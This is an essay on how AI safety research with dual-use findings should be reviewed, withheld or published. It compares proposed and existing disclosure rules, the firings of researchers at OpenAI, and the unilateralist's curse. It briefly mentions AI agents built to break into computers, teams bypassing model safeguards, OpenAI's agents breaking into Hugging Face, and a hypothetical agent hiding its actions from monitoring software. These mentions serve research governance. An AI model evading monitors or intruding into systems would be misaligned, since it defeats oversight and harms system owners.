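The tiers measure how much harm a false claim could do, whereas the main concern with dual-use work is that someone could misuse a true one. A speculative paper could contain a dangerous idea and still belong in T0. The T1 minimum includes a package for repeating the work, but the disclosure ladder appears only at T2, so an author who met only that minimum could publish a working attack without anyone considering who might use it.

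Two months earlier, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a different way to handle evidence that is too dangerous to publish. The proposal applied only to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would normally publish the evidence for a safety claim. If that was too risky, they would show it privately to a panel or approved auditors. If even that was too risky, they would have to weaken the claim. They could still mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

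The proposed rule would cover, among other cases, any paper that reports testing whether a model can help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks by itself, copy itself or deceive strategically, whatever the test found. This trigger is clearer than in most charters. The rule would give companies a reason not to exaggerate the need for secrecy, because they couldn't use any claim that nobody can check. Honest researchers would also lose the use of such claims, including those whose evidence really would help someone build a weapon. The panel could also decide that material was harmless enough to publish.

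### Who decides that something is too dangerous

Navaie wants a committee to approve each restriction. It must include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team where the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but from T2 upwards it still needs a named external reviewer. For T3 claims, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.

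The members fill in and sign a form with five parts. They describe who could misuse the material and on what scale, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. Then they choose a level on the ladder and set a date or condition for reconsidering. If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction.

Anyone can appeal a restriction through a public channel, and may argue that it is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A second committee then decides, and at least half its members must be new to the case. Neither Conjecture nor RAND publishes a comparable appeals process. The original committee members' names are public, so a challenger knows whose judgement to question, but a spy can also learn who has seen the material.

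Navaie doesn't say whether the members decide by vote or by consensus, or how quickly they have to answer. Under the procedure, the lead researcher helps judge their own work. A challenger may struggle to show that the feared misuse is implausible, because the description of it may be secret.

The larger gap is that the committee meets only when someone proposes to withhold something. Its purpose is to stop researchers from using "infohazard" as an excuse for secrecy, and it seems well designed for that, but it never reviews the work of an author who sees no danger and publishes everything. Apart Research's organisers avoided this problem at their biosecurity event by planning to review every submission.

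### Ten papers, then eight

Navaie checked ten AI safety papers against five yes-or-no markers to find out how far current practice falls short. One paper met the marker for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

The pilot covered only ten papers, and Navaie scored them all alone. The 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0 to about 28%, and for transparency from about 2% to 40%. So outside checks are probably uncommon, but the pilot can't show much more than that. A study of at least 30 papers, with two people scoring each, is under way.

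A separate trial tested whether the scoring guide is usable. Navaie gave eight influential papers 0, 1 or 2 points on each principle, and a second person scored three of them. The two gave the same score in 83% of 24 cases. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.79, which is good but based on only three papers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, one of the eight, scored 0 for transparency. All eight scored 0 for full reporting and for their accounts of uncertainty.

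The published averages don't support Navaie's further claim that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. Four papers on training models from human preferences averaged 0.75, and the papers on interpretability and on robustness scored 1 each. But a paper can earn a 1 with strong internal checks, so these scores don't contradict the pilot.

Neither exercise shows that high-scoring papers are more reliable or that the hazard committee would make good decisions. Navaie acknowledges this and describes ECAISA as a proposal that still needs testing. The testing would end with a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts ECAISA for one group of projects and compares the results with those of another group.

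Getting anyone to adopt ECAISA may be difficult, because a laboratory that followed it alone would pay for outside checks and committee time while its competitors did not. Conjecture had already struggled to get other organisations to copy its policy. Navaie would rather start with conferences, which could refuse papers that don't comply, and with funders, which could spend 5 to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Regulators could later add similar requirements to their codes and purchasing rules.

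### What earlier proposals asked for

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI made six recommendations after two years of meetings with companies, academics and others. Authors should report more about their work, including the computing power it took, and talk openly about its possible consequences. Research leaders should consider those consequences early and praise people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have thought about harm, and set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

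The separation was deliberate, because authors would stop admitting risks if reviewers rejected papers over them. The Partnership on AI also worried that a frank discussion of misuse might guide criminals, and suggested that reviewers could read the full discussion and the public an edited version. It also suggested the possibility of sorting AI research into risk levels like those for biology laboratories. The Biosecurity Data Levels are a later attempt to do this for data on pathogens.

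On its project page, the Partnership on AI listed several ways to time a release. Researchers could wait for a fixed date, or for an event such as another group coming close to the same result. The Partnership also foresaw that a company might present protecting its intellectual property as social responsibility.

Soon after GPT-4 came out, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that each AI company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read each paper's abstract, approve most papers at that stage, and review the rest in full within perhaps two weeks. Wasil and colleagues expected only 3 to 10 full reviews at the publication rates of the time. They left each company to decide whether the board's advice was binding.

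Researchers would first fill in a questionnaire. They would imagine that publishing had caused a catastrophe, defined as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and explain what might have happened. They would also say whether the same paper would have helped their own company, or pushed it to move faster, if a competitor had published it. This second question is useful because people more easily see the value of a method when someone else has it.

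Their third idea, "responsive release", would protect credit for researchers who keep a discovery quiet and might otherwise lose it to someone who publishes first. The researcher would put a dated copy in an encrypted store and publish it when another team announced something similar, or after a set time. Wasil and colleagues cite Robert Hooke, who published his law of springs as an anagram so he could later prove he had discovered it first. Anagrams are a poor way to keep a secret today, as Charles Hoskinson's scrambled version of Anthropic's title showed. The Partnership on AI had suggested a cryptographic hash instead, a short code computed from a document that can later prove the document existed without revealing its contents.

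Wasil and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses. Board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper their bosses wanted to publish. People might fill in the form as a formality, and two teams would still share the credit. The board would also weigh the company's commercial interests alongside catastrophic risk, as Google DeepMind's reviewers reportedly do.

### A score from 0 to 12

A committee or board still needs some way to compare one finding with another. Failure-First, a small project that studies how AI systems fail, published a numerical test for this in March 2026, which it calls the D-Score. A researcher gives a finding 0 to 3 points on each of four questions and adds them up:

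- How much practical detail does the write-up contain?
- How easily could someone reproduce the finding?
- How many systems does it affect?
- How far are defenders from having a remedy?

With a total of 0 to 3, the project publishes the finding in full. From 4 to 6, it restricts the details and seeks academic review. From 7 to 9, it coordinates with the affected companies and with safety institutes before publishing. At 10 or more, it withholds the finding until defences exist.

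Suppose a team discovers a way for an AI agent to hide its actions from the monitoring software that several companies use. The team drafts a detailed paper and a short summary that describes only the general problem. It scores both under current conditions, then again as if the companies had already fixed their software.

| Version | Detail | Ease of reproduction | Systems affected | Lack of defence | Total | Result |
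|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed paper, no fix | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | Coordinate with the companies |
| Summary, no fix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Restrict details and seek academic review |
| Detailed paper, after the fix | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Restrict details and seek academic review |
| Summary, after the fix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Publish in full |

The score helps the team see that it can lower the risk by cutting detail, waiting for a fix, or both. A colleague who disagrees can point to a particular number.

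But none of the four questions covers how bad the harm would be. A trick that makes a chatbot swear could receive the same total as one that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Adding the points also lets a low score offset high ones. If an attack works on only one version of one model and scores 0 for systems affected, its total can't exceed 9, which is too low for a recommendation to withhold it, even if millions of people used that version and had no defence.

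Failure-First partly makes up for this with a separate check before it publishes a new kind of weakness. The lead researcher has to consider whether publishing would create a new ability to do harm and whether the benefit to defenders would outweigh that harm. Failure-First's *The D-Score* presents the test as a proposal for what researchers should do. In its shorter public disclosure policy, which contains no score, the project promises to publish general patterns, keep working attacks private and tell the developer first.

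The researchers who want to publish also assign the points. Failure-First acknowledges that it assesses itself with little outside review, and it gave itself 9 out of 21 on its own measure of independence. It is also unclear whether outsiders would arrive at the same numbers. According to *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, there is little empirical research on how far reviewers agree, even in biology, where such assessments are official policy.

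### What authors do now

The best count of current practice comes from computer security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents built to break into computers. Companies use such agents to test their own defences, but criminals can also use them to attack. Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences.

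Dual-use risk came up in 31 of the papers (57%), but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if the researchers had reported a weakness to the company responsible, limited access to their program for security reasons, or advised defenders on stopping AI agents in particular. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged the risk, 7 reported a concrete countermeasure and 9 offered only general advice, such as tightening a system's settings. Happe and Cito found neither in the other 15.

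Authors were much more careful about their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as running the agent on an isolated computer. Those precautions do not protect anyone else once the code is public, and 21 of the 54 teams published theirs. Another 6 printed the prompts that drove the attacks. Only 4 said they had withheld or restricted the code for security reasons. Nine teams bypassed a model's safeguards during their work, and none reported telling the model's developer how they did it.

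Teams that released code or prompts were more likely to mention dual use than teams that didn't (70% against 44%). They may have thought more about what they were releasing. Still, the difference suggests that writing about a risk often doesn't stop researchers from publishing, though the Partnership on AI hoped it would change how they behave.

These figures describe what authors wrote, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. If every team that said nothing about its code had withheld it for safety, and general advice counted too, 38 papers would have had a countermeasure. Happe did the first round of scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then scored the papers again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. Happe and Cito traced later work from two papers, one of which was their own. Most of the 54 papers came out before the conferences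 adopted their 2026 rules, and the study covers one especially risky kind of research, so the figures may not hold for AI safety as a whole.

The study also differs from ECAISA on whether publishing code is good practice. Under Navaie's scoring guide, a team that publishes its code and tests can earn full marks for transparency, while Happe and Cito record the same act as a missing safeguard. Navaie would also give full marks for a well-documented restriction, but the 21 teams that published their code had proposed none, so no committee would have met.

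The new conference rules may not change much either. All six conferences can reject a paper over ethics, and two require a separate ethics section, which 37% of the papers had. Happe and Cito expect that authors could satisfy most of the rules by describing the people affected and the possible harms. They propose that conferences ask authors what they have done to prevent misuse and what harm they are prepared to accept.

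## How the rules compare and what happens when they are broken

Security conferences can reject a paper that breaks their ethics rules. Most AI organisations that have written rules for their own researchers don't say what happens to someone who breaks them. In the table below, "none stated" means the published text doesn't cover the point, and "not public" means outsiders haven't seen the text that would settle it.

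| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Default | Who decides | Levels of sharing | Exceptions | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI as a whole | Safety and security concerns | Publish, but less over time | None stated | None | None stated | None stated |
| MIRI, 2018 | Its researchers | Most new research | Keep internal | Everyone involved, by a staff member's account | None fixed | Work that all involved think should obviously be public | Not public |
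| Conjecture, 2022 | Employees, interns, collaborators | Information that could directly speed up AGI | Keep internal | Project leader and coordinator; all members must agree to relax a label | Secret, private, public | Ideas useful for safety with a very small chance of improving capabilities | Dismissal for an intentional leak |
| EleutherAI | Anyone who takes part, through community norms | Models larger or better than any existing one | Open | None stated | None | None stated | None stated |
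| Protein designers, 2024 | Each signer | A meaningful risk the signer can't resolve | Open | The signer | None fixed | Signers act in ways "appropriate for them" | None |
| RAND, 2025 | Project teams at its biosecurity centre | Every project | Review | The centre's leaders | Full, redacted, or selected recipients only | Fewer questions where a hazard is unlikely | None stated |
| IBBIS data scheme, 2025 | Approved applicants | A request for the screening study's data or code | Withhold | A committee of biosecurity experts | Tiers by hazard | Release once secrecy no longer matters | Not public |
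| Apollo Research, 2025 | Its staff | Every new project | Highest level of privacy | None stated | Varying, without names | None stated | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its researchers | Reportedly, sensitive work on generative AI | Reportedly, a six-month delay | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic | Its researchers | Every release | Case by case | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
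| Apart Research's biosecurity event, 2026 | Participating teams | Every submission | Review before release | The organisers | Public, or with code and data held back | None stated | None stated |
| ECAISA, proposed 2026 | Whoever adopts it | A request to withhold something | Open | A committee of at least three | Four, from public to delayed | A company's safety team may replace the outside expert | Rejection by a conference that adopts it |
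| Cryptography findings, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weaknesses in cryptography people use | Withhold the method | The companies, after consulting the US government | The public learns only that weaknesses exist | Not public | Not public |

### Deciders, appeals and release dates

The companies with the most capable models have published the least about who decides. Conjecture, RAND and IBBIS each name a person or body. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have named one internally, but a researcher thinking of joining either company can't find out who would judge her papers. Apollo also now publishes less about this than it did, because it stopped naming its director as the person who decides.

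None of the rules in force has a published appeal process. ECAISA includes one, but it is only a proposal. Conjecture's unanimity rule makes it harder to publish.

Dates for later release are almost as rare. IBBIS can declassify material once secrecy no longer matters, and ECAISA's committee would have to set a date or condition for every restriction. The only fixed period in the table is DeepMind's reported six months. Elsewhere, material can stay secret indefinitely because nobody is responsible for reviewing the decision to withhold it.

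Outsiders can check very little. They can see whether a protein designer published an evaluation with a new tool, but they would need access to each organisation's internal records to check whether Conjecture labelled a project correctly or whether RAND's leaders followed the recommendation from their own grid.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

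Those terms at least let readers know that something is missing. But OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Zvi also points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so nobody is assigned to check how it applies its rules on publishing and sharing research.

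### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people.

He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and he sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said staff did this all the time. Before sending it he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but outsiders could not open them.

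Aschenbrenner said that when he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had not considered the line sensitive, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon when it set up his team.

The dispute involved more than the alleged leak. Aschenbrenner had also written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or methods. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI told him when it fired him that it would only have warned him if he had not already received that formal warning. He said OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered who received the brainstorming document.

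OpenAI told its employees that it had fired him for leaking. A spokesperson later told Business Insider that the concerns he had raised internally, including with the board, had not led to his dismissal, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published the document or its findings. But if Aschenbrenner described the document accurately, it posed little danger to the public. A competitor might have learned something from the date, but nobody could have used the document to build a weapon or train a better model. Sending the board a security warning is hardly a leak, since board members oversee the company, but Aschenbrenner said his memo to them counted against him when OpenAI decided how severely to punish him for leaking.

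### Exit agreements that tied equity to silence

The month after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, Vox revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising it for life (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people that was probably worth millions of dollars.

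Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him admitting that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained papers showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity terms.

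On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the ban on criticism unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the language from its exit papers and apologised. The announcement did not release anyone from the duty to keep the company's secrets.

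The threat could deter former employees from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they risked losing a large sum of money. Aschenbrenner did not sign, and gave up equity worth close to $1 million. His equity had not yet vested, so the promise of 23 May would probably not have helped him. In 2026, Google made a similar concession over DeepMind's lifetime ban.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes it as a call for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. The signers accepted that companies had legitimate secrets, but asked them not to retaliate against anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This would have added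 a safety exception to the confidentiality contract, and none of the published rules in the table contains such an exception.

### Three more dismissals in 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three more people for mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Balesni had helped with the company's own inquiry.

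According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after a 1 September news story about the design of its Astra model. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

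Each reported a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Both said OpenAI also cited the disappearing messages. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove that access when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the news story.

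In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it would remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokesperson told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but also had other reasons for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

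The sharpest disagreement is over whether clear rules existed. OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a clear rule against sharing secrets but no clear rule on what an employee may tell an invited investigator.

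On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

A company may have reasons to stay quiet about a firing, including the privacy of the people involved. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* suggests that an explanation can also make the company look worse, as it did when OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong. But silence can worry the remaining staff, and a later denial may not help. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had punished dissent would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial does little to reassure them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were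 now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

Google gave just as little explanation in an earlier case. In March 2022 it fired Satrajit Chatterjee, who had led work on a paper disputing Google's claims about using AI to design chips. Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row* (2022) reports that Google had recently refused to publish the paper, telling his team that it did not meet the company's standards. Someone leaked the paper anonymously that month, and Chatterjee's lawyer denied that Chatterjee was responsible. Google said only that it had dismissed him "with cause", so the public can't tell whether he had broken a publication rule.

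### Charter and contract

No employer in these cases publicly argued that a researcher had released something dangerous. OpenAI spoke of leaks, policies and trust, which are the terms of a confidentiality contract. Under such a contract, the company only has to ask whether the information was confidential and whether the employee had permission to share it. Under a charter for dual-use research, it would have to answer harder questions, such as who could misuse the information, how much harm they could do, and whether the benefit to safety outweighs that harm.

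The two tests can produce opposite results. Aschenbrenner's line about 2027 might fail the contract's test and easily pass the charter's. Conversely, a former employee who combined published papers into instructions for making a dangerous virus might reveal no company secret, so the contract would not prohibit this.

The 2026 case is closer, because a leak about model design could do real harm. The fired researchers wrote that the September news story had undermined their work on limiting designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried publicly about a race to build such models. OpenAI could therefore have made a safety argument for keeping the design secret, but it defended the dismissals by citing its policies on sensitive information.

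A contract is easier to enforce than a charter because it has named parties and covers identifiable information, and an employer can ask a court to stop a breach or award damages. OpenAI's Charter is a promise to humanity in general, and it gives an employee no obvious way to sue if the company withholds a safety finding. Firing someone is even simpler than enforcing a contract. Most employment in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is at will, so a company can dismiss an employee for any lawful reason without proving a breach. Aschenbrenner accepted that OpenAI had "no obligation to keep me on staff".

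Since January 2026, a California statute has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. The statute does not cover reports to an outside nonprofit such as METR. Employees who want to hold a company to its safety promises have mostly had to turn to politicians. In July 2024, after employees had warned of rushed safety tests, five senators wrote to Altman to ask what OpenAI was doing to meet its public commitments, according to Whistleblower Network News.

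A good argument for judging breaches by the contract is that a confidentiality rule stops the least cautious researcher from deciding for everyone what to disclose. The company also does not have to explain in public why a secret is dangerous, which might reveal it. But the same rule protects trade secrets and embarrassing facts, and an employee who breaks it for a good reason has no better defence than one who breaks it for money.

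Conjecture tried to join the two by repeating its policy in its non-disclosure agreements. But the safety reasoning mattered mainly when someone chose a label. After that, Conjecture treated any disclosure without written approval as a breach, even a harmless one. Its staff at least had a document listing what they could say and to whom, while Korbak and Balesni say they had to rely on the working norms of the time.

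In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, and told its employees to share information with them except in listed categories. One category is model architectures, which Anthropic said carried a high risk of leaking. That explanation does not distinguish risks to the public from risks to Anthropic's business, but employees can check the list before talking to METR.

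## Should the same rules bind every researcher?

Employees are rarely the only people who know about a dangerous finding. Founders, visiting fellows, volunteers and outside testers may also know, and an AI agent may have made the discovery. Few charters cover all of them, and those that do seldom give them the same duties. The main argument for binding everyone is probabilistic.

### How one exemption raises the risk

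Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations where any member of a group can act for all of them. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. When anyone can release a finding, the most optimistic person decides whether it gets out. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is the problem that BlueDot Impact warned hackathon teams about.

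In the model, each person wants to release the finding only if that would do more good than harm, but each misjudges the effects a little. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one will mistake a harmful release for a beneficial one. If each of N people independently has a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten researchers know of a dangerous finding and each has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Now suppose each researcher needs the consent of a second person, who also wrongly approves 5% of dangerous findings. Both are wrong 0.25% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the ten pairs releases the finding is 1 − 0.9975^10, or about 2.5%. If one of the ten is a founder who may publish without asking anyone, that chance nearly triples,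 to about 7%.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced such a choice in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and a huge explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

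A careful researcher can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse on her own. Before publishing, she can imagine that everyone else with the same finding has decided to keep quiet, and ask what they might have noticed that she missed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum essay, works out what happens if everyone reasons this way. Suppose 15 researchers each judge a paper correctly 75% of the time, good and harmful papers are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they all act on their first impressions, a harmful paper gets published about 99% of the time. In the essay's solution, a researcher who thinks the paper is good publishes it only about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, that cuts the chance that a harmful paper gets published to about 43%, but a good paper then stays unpublished about 18% of the time.

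A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time. A charter that requires researchers to consult one another should therefore work much better than one that only encourages modesty. A laboratory also could not sensibly tell its staff to publish at random.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that existing institutions often contain the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials should catch them. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combined all three. A strict rule for everyone makes more sense for publication than for every conversation, because a reviewer can still catch a mistake in a rough idea, but no one can catch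 it after a dangerous method is published.

### What vetoes cost

The same arithmetic makes veto rules too cautious. If any of ten reviewers can veto a paper and each wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones, they will block about 40% of harmless papers. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. Conjecture's unanimity rule for relaxing a label has this flaw, since the most pessimistic member of a project can block the change.

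The table compares five rules for a finding that ten people know. Each person independently misjudges 5% of dangerous findings as safe and 5% of harmless ones as dangerous.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous finding gets out | Chance that a harmless finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release it alone | 40% | Almost zero |
| Anyone may release it with a second person's consent | 2.5% | Almost zero |
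| One named person decides for everyone | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three reviewers must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 40% |

The second rule appears to block few harmless papers partly because ten people can each try to publish. If a harmless paper has only one author and one approver, and either can stop it, it goes unpublished about 10% of the time.

Letting one person decide for the whole group removes the unilateralist's curse, even if that person is chosen arbitrarily. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide. One person's errors are as likely to favour release as secrecy, but nobody else corrects them, which is a reason to prefer a small panel to a single director like Apollo's.

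The table also gives equal weight to wrongly publishing a paper and wrongly withholding one. Nobody can take back a published recipe for a pathogen, but a wrongly withheld paper can still come out later. That justifies more vetoes for the most dangerous material, provided someone has to reconsider the decision on a set date.

### When people make the same mistakes

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues often share training, information and an employer. If all ten researchers always made the same mistakes, they would either all see the danger or all miss it, and the chance of a wrong release would fall from 40% to 5%. Likewise, ten reviewers with vetoes who always objected to the same papers would block only 5% of harmless ones.

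Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose that when a researcher wrongly thinks a finding is safe, the approver makes the same mistake half the time. Each pair then wrongly releases the finding 2.5% of the time, and the risk that at least one of ten pairs does so is 22%, compared with about 2.5% if researchers and approvers erred independently. If the approver always agrees with the researcher, the risk returns to 40%, the same as with no approver.

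A comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that if most people take their opinion on a subject from the same guru, their agreement counts for little more than the guru's own view. Armstrong saw this weakness in the dispute over bird flu experiments, where researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own. A reviewer from another field or organisation may know less about the work but is less likely to share the researchers' blind spots.

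### Respecting someone else's warning

Researchers disagree about which ideas are dangerous. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, another forum essay, argues that they should keep one another's secrets even when they find a colleague's warning absurd. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for a few people to know but dangerous if it spreads widely. If everyone felt free to repeat whatever they thought harmless, some dangerous ideas would get out, or researchers would stop confiding in anyone who disagreed with them.

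Without limits, such a rule would let a stranger stop people from ever mentioning birds by declaring them a hazard. The essay's rule lets people discuss anything they already knew or later discover for themselves. Under a more exact version in the comments, someone who would have learned the idea by a certain date anyway must stay silent only until then. This is hard to apply honestly, because a warning can steer a researcher towards the idea it concerns. Another commenter objected that a third person should not be able to silence people about a discovery that its author was happy to share. The essay's rule does not allow this, since it protects only the person who passed on the idea.

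One argument for uniform rules is that seniority is a poor guide to who is right about a new danger. If managers could dismiss a junior colleague's warning while their own warnings bound everyone, juniors would learn to keep their worries to themselves. When anyone raises a warning, a charter could ask everyone to stay quiet about the idea until reviewers have looked at it, without giving the person who raised it a permanent veto. That review would partly answer Beren's complaint that nobody can test a claim that an idea is too dangerous to share.

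Exempting leaders would be especially damaging. They tend to know the most secrets, talk to the most journalists and investors, and gain the most by hinting at a breakthrough. Staff who see an executive hint at one without review may decide that the rules depend on rank, and stop reporting their own slips. Conjecture bound its executives because its policy relied on people trusting them. Gillum and colleagues noted that senior scientists in biology often resist safety requirements. No AI organisation seems to have published figures on who breaks its rules, so there is little direct evidence on how much exempting leaders harms compliance.

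### Reasons to treat people differently

Researchers need different levels of access to do their jobs. Someone who tests whether a model can design a toxin has to see the results, but a recruiter doesn't. This is a good argument for need-to-know rules, but different access doesn't require different duties. Both people can follow the same rule to share a finding only with those on its access list, even if only one of them is on the list.

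The case for different treatment is stronger for junior and independent researchers. They need publications most because they have no established reputation, and a six-month delay that a professor would barely notice could keep a visiting fellow from getting their next job. They also often know least about why a reviewer objects. People in biosecurity have complained that experienced colleagues disagree about what is hazardous, explain their reasons mainly in private conversations, and have little time for those conversations. Newcomers therefore learn to defer to them without learning to judge hazards themselves.

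A paper's danger doesn't depend on its author's seniority, but a charter can reduce the burden on junior authors without exempting them. Reviewers could answer by a deadline and explain as much of their reasoning as they safely can. An organisation could also give newcomers some work they can probably publish, and write references that describe the quality of their secret work. These measures would not make the burden equal, because most hiring committees value a reference less than a paper, especially if they can't see the work.

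Some safety findings also deserve easier release, because other laboratories can use them to prevent harm. The rule should therefore vary with the content of the work, as ECAISA's tiers do, and the same exception can apply to every researcher. Exempting a whole safety team would be a mistake, because a team's name is a poor guide to what others can do with its results. Safety researchers, for example, helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT. The author can argue that a finding helps safety, but someone else should decide whether it qualifies for easier release.

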